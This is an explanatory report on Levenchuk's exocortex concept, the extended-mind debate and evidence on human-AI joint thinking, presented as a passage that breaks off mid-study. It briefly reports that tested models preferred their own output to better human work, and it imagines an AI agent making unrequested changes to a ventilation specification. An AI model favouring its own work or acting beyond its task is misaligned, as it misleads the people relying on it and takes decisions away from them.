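# Anatoly Levenchuk on the exocortex and thinking with AI

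## Levenchuk's career and his model of a thinking agent

Anatoly Levenchuk (born 1958) is a Russian systems engineer, strategy consultant and textbook author who writes online under the name ailev. Systems engineering is the discipline of designing and running large technical projects, such as an airliner or a power station, in which many kinds of specialist must fit their work together. Levenchuk has spent years teaching the way of thinking that such projects demand, and he holds that nobody does this thinking with the brain alone. People reason with notes, tables, computer models and, more recently, AI programs. He calls these aids an *exocortex*. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a similar idea, the extended mind, in 1998, when they argued that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind. Levenchuk has a more practical interest in what a person, a company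 or an AI program must learn in order to think well with such aids. He has set out his answers in courses and, from 2025, in the First Principles Framework, a written specification for reasoning.

### From programming to textbooks

Levenchuk took a chemistry degree at Rostov State University in southern Russia but went to work in its computer centre, and later led a group of programmers at the city's medical college. These details come from *Levenchuk Anatoly*, a biography on the site of TechInvestLab, an internet incubator he founded. In 1987 he set up the Rostov City Computer Science Club, one of the city's first private enterprises, and in those years he developed thirteen lecture courses for local programmers. He moved to Moscow in 1989 and became a management consultant. One of his companies worked with Moscow State University on software for teaching computer science, but he spent most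 of the 1990s building Russia's new securities market.

Engineering later became more prominent in Levenchuk's career. Ontolog Forum, a community interested in formal descriptions of what exists in a given field, lists him in its profile *Anatoly Levenchuk* as principal consultant on a reform of systems engineering in the nuclear industry from 2008 to 2011. He also founded the Russian chapter of INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering. His Russian-language blog, "Laboratory Log", has more than 3,000 subscribers. He had kept it for almost twenty years when he supplied his speaker profile, *Левенчук Анатолий*, to SQA Days, a series of software conferences. By then he was scientific head of the School of System Management, now called Aisystant. Levenchuk (2023) wrote in *Toward an Ontology for Third Generation Systems Thinking* that several hundred people a week were learning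 from the school's curriculum.

His fullest account of how an agent thinks is in the course "Systems Thinking", which was called "Practical Systems Thinking" for a couple of years. The course has no byline, but Aisystant's *Introduction* to it gives the author's blog address as ailev.livejournal.com, which is Levenchuk's, and describes a sequence of courses that closely matches the one in his signed paper. This report therefore treats the wording as his. A separate course with a similar name, "Introduction to Systems Thinking", is by Tseren Tserenov, the school's founder and managing partner, whose name appears at the end of Aisystant's *Preface*. Levenchuk wrote his course in Russian, and all English quotations from it come from the school's rough translation.

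Levenchuk has rewritten the text repeatedly. Two versions for a course on systems engineering thinking came out in 2014 and 2015, a book and an online Coursera course followed in February 2018, and he began a ninth rewrite in May 2023. He keeps rewriting it partly because he thinks methods of thinking go out of date much as engineering methods do, and he warns students against textbooks published before about 2017.

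### The word "exocortex"

The term "exocortex" combines the Greek for "outside" with the Latin for "bark", which anatomists also use for the outermost layer of the brain. People were using it well before Levenchuk's course. Ben Houston, who came up with it as a cognitive science student, dated it to October or November 1998 in a comment under False Positives' *Found Words* (2005), a blog post about the word. He added that the word "has actually been coined a few times". In *Origins of the Term Exocortex*, Houston (2025) moved the date to late 1999. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) brought the word to a wider public.

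Houston originally defined the exocortex as an organ outside the brain that helps with high-level thinking. This definition doesn't require a neural implant, and the writer of the 2005 post counted slide rules and pocket calculators as examples. Houston didn't object at the time. He had just drafted a Wikipedia article on the term and thought his draft focused too much on neural implants.

Twenty years later, Houston defines the exocortex more strictly. He starts from the anatomy of the brain, where newer layers regulate older ones. The neocortex modulates emotion and action, and the prefrontal regions supervise planning. An exocortex would be another such layer, built by engineers. It would track a person's mental state, steer attention, correct faulty reasoning and keep long trains of thought stable. It must have "regulatory access", meaning a part in the loops that govern how a thought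 unfolds. A search engine or an AI assistant extends what someone can do without entering those loops, so it does not qualify, and Houston concludes that no existing technology does.

One ancestor he names is the American computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, whose *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) looked forward to a "very close coupling" of people and electronic computers, with people setting the goals and judging the results. Houston thinks Licklider came close to the idea but did not conceive of a new regulating layer. Envisioning's *Exocortex*, an entry in a technology institute's glossary, gives a definition that is narrow in a different way. It requires a direct two-way interface with the brain and counts keyboard-based chatbots as forerunners at most.

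Levenchuk defines "exocortex" very broadly. In the rough translation of his course, an exocortex takes "the form of any means of note-taking, even pen-paper". The school uses the word just as broadly, and another of its courses, in Aisystant's *Functions of the exocortex*, extends it to task planners, calendars and ChatGPT.

Houston would call this drift, and he has a point, since a word that covers both a pencil and a neural implant cannot distinguish between them. Still, the two views overlap, because steering attention is on Houston's list of what an exocortex should do and is also the main job Levenchuk gives to notes. An obvious blank in a half-filled project table redirects the user's attention, but only if someone has drawn up the columns beforehand and the user looks at the table, whereas Houston wants a system that intervenes by itself. The broad sense therefore relies on the user's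 habits, as does Levenchuk's model of an agent.

### Organism and personality

In the course, an agent is anything that thinks and changes the world: a person, an AI agent or an organisation. Levenchuk bases this idea on the computer. A universal computer can carry out every possible computation, given enough memory and time. By analogy, he describes a "universal creator" that can carry out every possible transformation of physical objects, given enough energy and time. A creator contains a computer, which supplies the program for the transformation. A human being is a universal creator whose computer is, in his phrase, "mainly in the brain".

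The "mainly" is deliberate, and his signed paper helps explain it. In it, Levenchuk draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who sees computer science as the study of physical devices that compute. These include electronic machines, brains, and "collectives of humans altogether with their computers". If thinking is computation, and physical devices do the computing, then thinking need not happen only in the brain. The devices that take part in a piece of reasoning may well include a notebook.

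With that in place, Aisystant's *The course "Systems Thinking" teaches* divides an agent into two parts.

The *organism* is the hardware. It includes the body and the *exobody*, which is the equipment that extends the body, such as the exocortex. Levenchuk also includes resources that the agent owns, such as tools that add to its physical powers. For a collective agent like a company, the organism is all the members' bodies together.

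The *personality* is the software, made up of all the agent's skills. A skill does nothing until it engages the organism, and the agent then performs some work by that skill's method. Some skills are applied, such as growing sunflowers or repairing a synchrotron. Others concern looking after oneself, from sleeping and eating to starting a family. The skills of general thinking make up the *intellect*.

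Each of these thinking skills combines the ability to reason with the concepts of a theory and the ability to use the tools that go with it. If an engineer keeps a table of everything a project depends on, the laptop and the table belong to her organism, while her skill at deciding what to put in each column and her ease with the software belong to her personality. Levenchuk remarks that one modelling program can easily replace another while the theory behind the work remains, which is why people usually name a method after its theory rather than its tools. On this account, training someone to use notebooks well helps much more than giving them a better notebook.

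Parts of the scheme are questionable. Ownership is an odd test for what belongs to an organism, because a borrowed reference book helps a reader think as much as a bought one. Programs are also hard to classify, since a spreadsheet is normally called software but the scheme counts it as part of the hardware of the engineer who uses it. The argument from physics shows at most that notebooks and laptops take part in a computation. Someone who thinks a mind requires more than computing could accept the argument and still believe that the engineer thinks but her laptop does not.

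Levenchuk concedes some of the difficulty. He uses "thinking" in a narrow sense for the computations of the intellect and in a broad sense for the computations of any skill. He doubts whether "computation" covers everything the intellect does. In his example, people check an idea about the far side of the Moon by building a spacecraft, sending it there to take measurements, and then thinking further. He writes that it "is not clear" whether building the spacecraft was part of the thinking. He also leaves open what thinking amounts to in an organisation.

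### The intellect stack

Intellect differs from other skills in the kind of difficulty it deals with. In Aisystant's *System thinking as a strong/universal/common*, Levenchuk distinguishes tasks, for which somebody already has a method and the resources, from problems, where it is unclear what to do or even which field of knowledge applies. Treating some diseases is now a task, he notes, while treating others is still a problem. Intellect turns problems into tasks. The agent first finds a method that might work, which Levenchuk calls strategising, and then plans the tasks that will carry it out.

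He has a simple argument for why applied skills cannot do this job. In Aisystant's *Emergence and division of labor*, he makes the generous assumption that a person can master one professional method a year. After thirty years, that person would have learned thirty of the tens of thousands of methods in use, and the first would be obsolete. People therefore specialise, but someone still has to work out which specialists a new project needs, and that requires a way of thinking that isn't specific to any one field.

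Levenchuk's candidate is the *intellect stack*, an ordered list of sixteen general methods of thinking. He compares it to a pile of paper sheets, in which each method is easier to explain using those beneath it. Conceptualization is at the bottom, systems engineering is at the top, and the methods between them include mathematics, physics, logic and ethics. Aisystant's *Composition of thinking methods of the intellect stack* goes through all sixteen and assigns each a role, as in a play.

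*Conceptualization* is the skill of picking something out from its background and naming it. The role of someone using this skill is the poet, "one who gives names". An engineer conceptualizes when they notice that three departments keep having trouble with the same unnamed thing and name it.

*Composure* is the skill of keeping attention on the things one has named. (The translators also render it as "coherence" and "concentration", and Levenchuk uses "Self-Collectedness" in his own English paper.) Levenchuk considers anyone who practises it a cyborg, because nobody should trust the attention of a bare brain without at least pen and paper. The exocortex therefore enters at the second of sixteen levels, and every method above that level depends on it. In the theory of concepts, for instance, he observes that keeping in mind what type of thing one is discussing takes composure, and hence writing.

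*Rhetoric*, near the top, shows how the dependence is supposed to work. A speaker who wants to persuade someone first needs a sound model of the situation, which comes from research. She also needs ethics, to avoid talking people into doing harm, and the theory of concepts, to find metaphors that convey her point. Levenchuk thinks a student with none of these is not ready to learn rhetoric.

He calls the order of the stack "quite conditional", admits that it isn't very clear which method supports which, and says he chose it mainly because it makes teaching easier. He expects rival stacks to appear. The stack is therefore best read as a syllabus rather than a finding about how minds work.

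Levenchuk justifies the syllabus by arguing that learning matters more than talent. In the summary of a 2023 conference talk on the SQA Days site, he wrote that people are born with roughly equal intelligence, at least compared with cats, and that the dramatic differences between adults come from what they have learned. Aisystant's *Conceptual Minimum of a Modern Person* states more bluntly that a trained "non-talent" will "easily outperform" an untrained person with natural gifts. He grants that genes matter somewhat, but argues that a potentially brilliant child raised by wolves would not even be able to speak, and that the self-taught geniuses of legend turn out to have read a great deal.

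According to Levenchuk, training is worthwhile because it lays down "rails", so that someone who has learned to multiply never has to reinvent multiplication. His example from systems thinking is a pair of scissors, which consists of a cutting unit and a handle for the person cutting paper, but of two halves and a screw for the engineer at the factory. A student who has absorbed the difference between the parts that do a job in use and the parts an object is assembled from can apply it to a hospital or a software product without effort, and keep her slow, demanding thinking for problems that are really new.

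The part about rails is plausible, but the part about talent is weaker than he makes it sound. Comparing a trained ordinary person with an untrained gifted one doesn't show whether talent matters between two people with the same training, which is what a believer in talent would ask. The wolf child shows that upbringing is necessary, which hardly anyone denies, and all human differences will look small on a scale that includes cats. He bases the claim on his experience of teaching the subject at universities every year since 2012, not on test results from before and after the course. It would be enough for his purposes to argue, more modestly, that effort should go into training because people can change their training but not their genes.

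Levenchuk admits that reading about the methods won't be enough. He compares his textbook to a manual on riding a bicycle, and the online course makes students fill in many tables about their own projects at work.

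## Notes, planners and models as parts of thinking, up to 2024

For Levenchuk, filling in those tables is systems thinking, and he expects graduates to keep doing it at work. In Aisystant's *Features of presenting educational material*, he writes that an hour in the modeller, the program that holds the tables, may include only ten minutes with the textbook. A student who reads every page carefully but skips the exercises has therefore covered a sixth of the course, and one who skims at three times the speed has covered an eighteenth.

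### From managing attention to the exocortex

Levenchuk's slides on systems thinking in enterprise engineering date from 2016 or later, because they cite a modelling standard released that year. In them he describes managing attention at several levels, with the engineer zooming to a level of detail and then selecting what matters there. He also defines a practice as a discipline plus a technology, meaning that competent people need tools to support what they know. The tools he shows are architecture diagrams and engineering standards. He teaches all this without the word "exocortex", and it is hard to say when he took it up.

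In a talk summary from August 2020 on the SQA Days site, Levenchuk called systems thinking a way to manage "the collective attention" in complex projects. The 2024 version of his course uses the word "exocortex", though he may well have used it earlier on his blog or in lectures. By then his examples of thinking tools included pen and paper, text editors, the online workspaces Notion and Coda, and simulations that model a physical system at several scales.

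### The rule that thinking needs writing

Levenchuk writes in the 2024 text on Aisystant's site that anyone who isn't writing or modelling, on a computer or at least on paper, is "not thinking systemically". He uses "writing" to mean ordinary prose in which the author keeps track of what type of thing each word refers to, and "modelling" to mean tables and formal languages.

His main reason is that relying on one person's biological memory alone "has no hope", as he writes in the same Aisystant course. Pen and paper also make attention easier to direct, since people are less likely to forget what they have written down during a busy working day. Written results are also easier to exchange. In his introduction to the course, also from Aisystant, he explains that systems thinking has an informal part, where people guess at solutions, and a formal part, where they criticise the guesses and take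 seriously only those that survive. Colleagues can criticise a guess only after someone has shared it.

Taken literally, the rule is too strong, and it conflicts with Levenchuk's own aim of laying down rails for thought. An engineer he trained might see at a glance that the plan for a new hospital leaves out the night staff. She would be doing what he trained her to do, without writing anything down. The rule works better as advice for long projects with many people, where nobody can take in the whole situation at a glance.

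The school uses a shorter version, "no writing - no thinking", in a separate course on modelling and concentration, which it formed in 2023 by merging two older courses. Aisystant's introduction to that course has no named author, so its claims are best credited to the school rather than to Levenchuk.

The school gives another reason for the rule. Aisystant's *Thinking by writing/modeling as a way to maintain attention* borrows psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and argues that writing prompts the slow kind. It describes employees who use their manager as a "human ChatGPT / Google", and says some of their questions disappear if the manager asks them to describe the situation and suggest a solution first. An employee could throw the description away afterwards and still have done the thinking, so the benefit doesn't depend on storing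 it.

Some writers report the same from their own experience. In *On Being Written*, Dron (2023) calls writing "an active participant in my cognition" and admits to not knowing what to think about a subject before writing about it. But both this and the school's story about managers are testimony, and neither shows how often writing works better than a conversation or a quiet walk.

### What the exocortex is for

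The school gives most weight to directing attention. A planner reminds people of tasks, from an important report to a coat for the dry cleaner, and a calendar divides the day among a person's different roles. Aisystant notes that students who fill in the course tables often discover they have neglected the commercial side of their project. For groups, Aisystant's *Using the exocortex* recommends keeping a meeting's agenda on a shared screen throughout, so that everyone can see when the discussion has strayed from it.

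The exocortex also holds more than a person can remember. The school suggests a card index like that of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who linked his notes by number. Someone who has an idea on the bus writes it down at once in a phone or a to-do list, with a few words about how it arose. At a fixed time, such as once a week, they go through these quick notes and move the good ones into a permanent collection, where every note has the same format and links to related notes. Without a fixed time, the quick notes pile up unread. The school's writers add that "breakthrough ideas" come from the links. That may happen, but they give no evidence that people who link their notes have more of these ideas.

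Software can also take over repeated steps, such as compiling a report from a template or transcribing calls, and it can show a person's work to others. A planner shows someone's real workload if they do only what is listed in it, which is a demanding condition.

Aisystant's *Operation of coherence* gives age as another reason to prepare such tools. It says the ability to memorise and recall things quickly starts to decline after 30 and gets much worse after 44, so people should have a working exocortex by then. The general advice is sensible, but the school cites no source for such exact ages.

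Its best example is a checklist for launching an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of something to randomly chosen groups of customers and compares the results. The school complains that teams keep discovering that somebody has launched a test without writing down what they are testing, how, or how they will evaluate the results. It recommends a checklist of these items and training the team to use it.

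For example, an online shop might try out a shorter order form. On the first line of the checklist, the marketer writes that the new form drops the telephone number and changes nothing else. On the second, she writes that half of visitors will see it for two weeks. On the third, she commits to judging it by the share of visitors who complete an order.

The third line matters most. Without it, she could check ten measures afterwards, such as order size or time on the page, and report whichever had improved. If the new form makes no difference and the ten measures are independent, the chance that at least one appears to show an effect at the usual 5% significance threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Choosing one measure in advance reduces that chance to 5%.

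Besides serving as a reminder, the checklist makes her commit to a decision before she sees results that might tempt her to change it. A colleague can also look at it before the test goes live. But it doesn't show whether completed orders are the right thing to measure, and she can still fill it in carelessly.

### How much a person can hold in mind

To support its case, the school says an adult can keep attention on seven plus or minus two simple objects, or about three complex ones, while a job may involve hundreds. It gives no source for either limit.

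The first comes from the psychologist George Miller, whose 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* observed that people can repeat back about seven items, such as digits or words, after hearing them once. Miller counted in "chunks", units that a person already knows. The letters F, B, I, C, I, A are two chunks for someone who knows of the FBI and the CIA, rather than six.

Later research lowered the number. People reach seven partly by silently repeating the items and grouping them as they go. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that prevented this and put the limit at about four chunks, with most adults between three and five. The school's figure for complex objects has held up better. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which several variables affected one another. Performance fell sharply between three variables and four, and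 at five variables people did no better than chance.

The school's figure of seven is therefore too high, and the lower true limit strengthens the case for notes. But the research also points to another way around the limit. Chess masters can take in a position from a real game at a glance because they see familiar groups of pieces where a beginner sees twenty separate ones. Training like Levenchuk's should similarly give engineers larger chunks to think with, which would help them even without a notebook.

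The school also claims that notes let people keep hundreds of objects in attention "without a loss of quality". This confuses storage with attention. An engineer with 300 rows in a table can return to any of them, but she still compares only a few at a time. If row 12 contradicts row 240, she may never notice unless she sorts the table or has software check it. A program can search and compare rows with fixed columns, which is a good reason to prefer tables to loose notes.

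Psychologists call the use of outside aids to reduce mental work *cognitive offloading*. In Popular Science's *How documenting everything changes your brain*, the psychologist Julia Soares says it generally improves performance, though the magazine adds that it has a drawback. A research review, *The Cognitive Architecture of Digital Externalization*, treats its value in solving problems separately from its effects on learning and memory. Levenchuk's students need to solve problems, but they also need to learn and remember. They can safely leave dates and part numbers in a planner, but if they leave the concepts there too, they have nothing to guide their thinking.

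### Otto's notebook

Everything so far would hold even if notes were only good tools, but Levenchuk goes further in the 2024 text and writes that human thinking takes place throughout the body and beyond it. The best-known argument for such a view is in Clark and Chalmers's paper *The Extended Mind*. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Memory Shortcut, With a Little Help From Friends* illustrates the view with calculating on paper, but Clark and Chalmers's most famous example is about memory.

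Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook of information he needs. He looks up the address in it and sets off too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry explains his behaviour in the same way that Inga's memory explains hers. They hold that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count as thinking outside it.

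Clark and Chalmers don't count every notebook as part of its owner's mind. Otto's counts because he always has it to hand, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what he finds in it. They also suggest, less firmly, that he must have consciously accepted the entry in the past.

A personal planner could meet these conditions, but a project model usually doesn't, because other people have written much of it. Levenchuk also wants his students to criticise the model, so an engineer who trusted it the way Otto trusts his notebook would be misusing it.

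The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think the argument confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. They joke that, by this reasoning, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They add that ink marks, unlike thoughts, mean something only because people have agreed how to read them. Human memory also has quirks that notebooks lack, such as a tendency to retain the first and last items on a list best.

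Clark replies that nobody claimed the notebook thinks by itself. A single neuron doesn't either, and both should be judged by the part they play in the whole system. People can also reason with diagrams they picture in their heads, such as the overlapping circles that stand for sets, and these get their meaning from convention, as notes do. John Sutton, another defender of the extended mind, accepts that notes and memories work differently and sees this as the point of having notes. He argues that brains and notebooks can form one system because each does what the other does badly.

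Robert Rupert offers a simpler alternative, that thinking stays in the head but depends heavily on the tools around it. This view predicts the same behaviour from Otto, so an experiment is unlikely to decide between the two views.

Levenchuk cites "the 4E thesis", an umbrella term for the views that thinking is embodied, embedded, enacted and extended. One can accept some of these views and reject others. Rupert's position is roughly the embedded view, and he rejects the extended one. The embedded view is enough to support Levenchuk's conclusion that students should train with modelling tools and not just in their heads. It is also enough to justify the planner, the shared agenda and the A/B checklist. Levenchuk can even keep his rule about writing, if he means that systems thinking is a practice that includes making models, much as carpentry includes using a saw.

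Levenchuk needs the stronger thesis when he calls modern intellect a "human-machine calculator", or when he counts the exocortex as part of the agent's organism and means this as more than a convenient classification. His practical advice doesn't depend on it. Researchers on external memory have also moved from debating its status relative to internal memory to "more pragmatic views" of how it supports people, according to Feng and Liu's *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era*.

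### Distraction and the user's responsibility

A phone that holds someone's planner usually holds their social media as well. The school's writers concede that people lose hours to scrolling, but they blame the people rather than the gadgets. They say the exocortex only lets users do what they like, want and consider important, and that readers themselves added more than a hundred sources to their news feeds.

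This answer was better when people chose everything in their feeds. Social networks now routinely show users posts from accounts they never followed, and their owners earn more when people stay longer. Otto's notebook, by contrast, contains only what he wrote in it, and nobody makes money when he spends longer reading it. In *Otto's Dystopian Notebook*, Mullen sees AI as a possible source of limitless attention for people to use as they wish, but finds this hard to imagine because the systems we know have been exploitative.

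The school's answer also fits poorly with its own teaching. If an agenda on a screen can hold a group's attention without much effort from the group, a feed can draw attention away just as easily. Aisystant's *Sustaining attention as one of the functions of consciousness* describes a customer service team that helps whoever shouts the loudest, and contrasts this with a queue that ranks requests by urgency and importance. The queue changes the team's surroundings, which works better than telling the staff to concentrate harder.

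They seem to partly accept this. On the same page, they say it doesn't matter which exocortex people choose for written thinking, as long as they write. Yet they end their defence of gadgets by advising readers to choose one that helps them break bad habits, which would be pointless advice if the design made no difference. In *Forget Chatbots. You Need a Notebook*, the computer scientist Cal Newport more directly recommends paper, because he thinks office workers already have so many distracting digital tools that they have no time left to think hard.

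A more defensible version of the school's view is that, even if a company designed the feed to be hard to leave, the user is often the only person who can delete it tonight, and waiting for the company to change won't help. But this depends on the user having the power to change things. An employee whose manager expects an answer within five minutes can't turn off notifications the way a freelancer can. The school does assign responsibility to "the individual and the team", and in an office the team's share may well be larger.

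## AI assistants and the idea of a joint thinker, from 2023

A planner or a card index holds only what somebody has put into it, but chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, produce answers that their users have never written down. A chatbot can suggest the columns for a project table, fill them in and criticise the result. Levenchuk wants his students to learn these skills, so a chatbot is hard to place in a model that separates an engineer's skills from her equipment.

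In the 2024 text of his course, on Aisystant's site, Levenchuk calls modern intellect "a human-machine calculator" and adds that it is often collective, because groups of people think with the support of computers. ("Calculator" probably translates a Russian word for anything that computes.) He lists AI both as a tool for thinking, like notes, and as an agent, like people and organisations. He says computers may also get help with their thinking from other computers and perhaps from people, and that his textbook may have AI readers too.

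Levenchuk's boldest version of the idea is a superintelligence built "as a hybrid of computer intelligences and human intelligences". His course gives it half a sentence, in a list of things that people create with systems thinking, which also includes an airliner and a purebred sheep. He doesn't explain there how the hybrid would work or why it would be cleverer than the computers alone. *Co-evolutionary hybrid intelligence is a key concept for the world intellectualization* (2022), a paper by other authors, makes a similar proposal at more length. It rejects the view of AI as one more independent tool and predicts that people and machines developing together will solve problems that humanity has so far failed to solve, such as pandemics and control of the global climate.

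Levenchuk says little about AI risk in this part of his teaching. In Aisystant's *Second and third generation of the systemic approach*, he lists AI ethics among the subjects he expects to become easier to discuss once people stop treating the individual human as the centre of the world. He would like a word such as "agenthood" to replace "humanity". A neutral vocabulary may well help, but it leaves open which agents stay in control, which anyone worried about AI will want to know.

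### Exocortex, colleague or member

Suppose an engineer is planning a hospital and asks an assistant to find contradictory rows in her table of 300 dependencies. She checks each pair it finds and corrects the table herself. The assistant works as a very good search function and fits easily into her exocortex. Anthropic's lesson *how multiplayer agents differ* calls this a "single-player" agent, which "operates as an extension of you" and has your credentials. The engineer keeps control and answers for whatever goes out under her login.

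Levenchuk's model is awkward to apply to an AI assistant because the assistant has skills of its own. In the model, the exocortex is part of the organism, the hardware, while skills make up the personality. Unlike a notebook, an assistant that can reason about ventilation has many skills, including some that the engineer lacks. If it belongs to her organism, her hardware contains a second set of skills that isn't part of her personality. She also probably rents the assistant from a company that can replace the underlying model overnight, and she would be unwise to trust it as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook.

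If she gives the assistant its own account and leaves it to settle the ventilation specification with suppliers while she sleeps, it is much closer to a colleague. Anthropic calls an agent with its own identity and credentials "multiplayer", and the team decides what it may use. Levenchuk also allows for agents like this in Aisystant's *Temptation of complexity*, where he makes the smallest unit of an organisation "a human or an AI agent".

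In Aisystant's *Intelligent agents in systems*, he also offers a rough test of when software deserves this treatment. The program must be able to predict future states of itself and the world, think of improvements, choose the best one, and then plan and carry it out. He thinks people should reason about AI past that level as they reason about people. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) reaches a similar view, citing research on organisations that have adopted AI, where old principles of human management seem to apply quite directly to mixed teams.

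Colleagues sometimes take initiative that isn't welcome. Levenchuk describes a factory that receives an order for a copper heat exchanger. Its engineers make the walls thinner to save copper and improve heat exchange, but when the customer turns it on, the thin walls hum loudly. An AI agent could make a similar "improvement" to a ventilation specification. Levenchuk advises treating every change as a hypothesis and designing projects so that one mistake doesn't ruin the whole. He compares the manager of a small system to a gardener who can look after every seedling, and the manager of a large one to a forester who can put out fires and chase away poachers but can't decide where each tree will grow.

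The forester comparison describes managing many agents realistically, but it is worrying for a hospital's oxygen supply, where somebody needs to know about every pipe. It also leaves responsibility unclear. The hospital can sue a contractor who thins the copper but not an AI agent, so either the person who gave the agent the task or the company behind it has to answer for the result. Anita Williams Woolley, who studies organisations at Carnegie Mellon University, wants the people in such teams to provide "context, judgment, and accountability".

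Levenchuk's model also allows for a larger thinker, since a firm can be an agent. The engineer, her assistant, their colleagues and the shared table might then think together as a *joint cognitive system*, and a hybrid superintelligence would presumably be a thinker of this kind. On this account, the engineer and her assistant are both members of a larger system, rather than the assistant being part of the engineer, and control depends on how the organisation works. In Aisystant's *Target System and Collective System Thinking*, Levenchuk says systems thinking mainly supports groups that agree on what they are making and know "who is the boss". That condition doesn't require the boss to be human. A large organisation also makes it easier for each member to blame another when something goes wrong.

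His texts support all three answers, which he treats as compatible. He says that a person or an AI can be equipment in a project and play a role in it at the same time, and that a tool can be "even another person". Whether the assistant is a tool or a colleague therefore depends on the work. It is equipment when it searches the table and a role-player when it negotiates. Levenchuk (2026), in *First Principles Framework (FPF)*, names tools and AI agents separately, but Yager, in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Artificial Imagination*, blurs the distinction by proposing an exocortex for scientists made up of many AI agents. Each agent would have a catalogue of the others' abilities to help it choose where to send its messages.

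Treating the assistant as a member of a larger agent seems to fit Levenchuk's idea of collective intellect best, since the assistant's skills don't have to belong to the engineer. But this doesn't settle who signs off the oxygen pipes. For that, the team has to agree in advance which decisions the assistant may take, especially as it can move from searching to negotiating without anyone noticing. Levenchuk recommends writing down what is known about each agent before dividing up the thinking. It would be sensible to list each agent's permissions as well.

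### Does the combination think better?

"Better" could mean better than the person alone, or better than either the person or the AI alone. Woolley and her coauthors call the second *complementarity*. Levenchuk's everyday advice only requires that people do better with AI than without it, but a hybrid superintelligence requires complementarity, because if the AI does better by itself, there is no performance reason to include people.

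*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pools 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination scored 0.46 higher than the people, but where the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text and images, although only about a tenth of the effects came from creative tasks.

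Two of the experiments show the pattern. When sorting pictures of birds, people got 81% right, the AI got 73%, and the two together got 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI got 73%, and the two together got 69%.

Simple arithmetic shows why the reviews went badly. If the person and the AI make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on roughly 48 of every 100 reviews, and the AI will be right on about 33 of those and the person on about 15. If she always defers to the AI, they will get 73 of the 100 right. If she wrongly overrules the AI on seven of the 33, she must rightly overrule it on at least eight of the 15 to beat that score. So she needs to know when the AI is wrong, which is hard for someone who gets barely more than half of the reviews right on her own.

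Most of these experiments predate the chatbots people now use, and many involved programs that only offered a label or a score. Newer studies cover richer exchanges, with mixed results. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on new product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. This supports the idea of a human-machine intellect in the modest sense, but the comparison doesn't include the AI working alone.

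Andrew Bean and colleagues did include it, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full descriptions, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that could use any method it liked. Users often left out important details, and they didn't always pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. The models dated from 2024, and later ones may ask better questions. Still, all the medical knowledge was available in the conversation, and most of it didn't make it into people's answers. Levenchuk could fairly cite this as a reason to train the human user.

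People are also poor judges of whether they are thinking better. In 2025 the evaluation group METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks and allowed AI on a random half. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that AI did speed programmers up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

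### A proof and a set of office tasks

Two cases from November 2026 give some idea of what a person can still contribute. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

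Alpöge and an AI together solved a problem that had defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years. It is a very impressive example of joint thinking, but nobody ran the experiment without Alpöge, so one can't tell how much the guidance mattered. Alpöge's own account suggests that it mattered less near the end. The pair also had the unusual advantage of a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Neither partner had to trust the other about whether a step was valid, whereas the person judging hotel reviews had to guess when to overrule the AI. The proof ran to 17 million lines, and Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

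Most office work has no such checker. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

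Levenchuk's course tries to teach people to pick out what matters, so these results fit his view. An engineer who can look at ten correct statements about a hospital and see which two should change the plan would add something the models lacked. A model that prefers its own work is also a poor judge of when to defer to a person. But Epoch's findings about the models' own work don't show how much a trained partner would have improved it, and later models may not have the same weakness.

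### What people lose by offloading

Heavy use of assistants might wear away the judgement that a person needs to supply. The best-known evidence comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They divided 54 participants from the Boston area into three groups and asked them to write short essays on questions such as what happiness is. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third had no tools. Participants had about 20 minutes per essay and wore headsets that recorded their brains' electrical activity.

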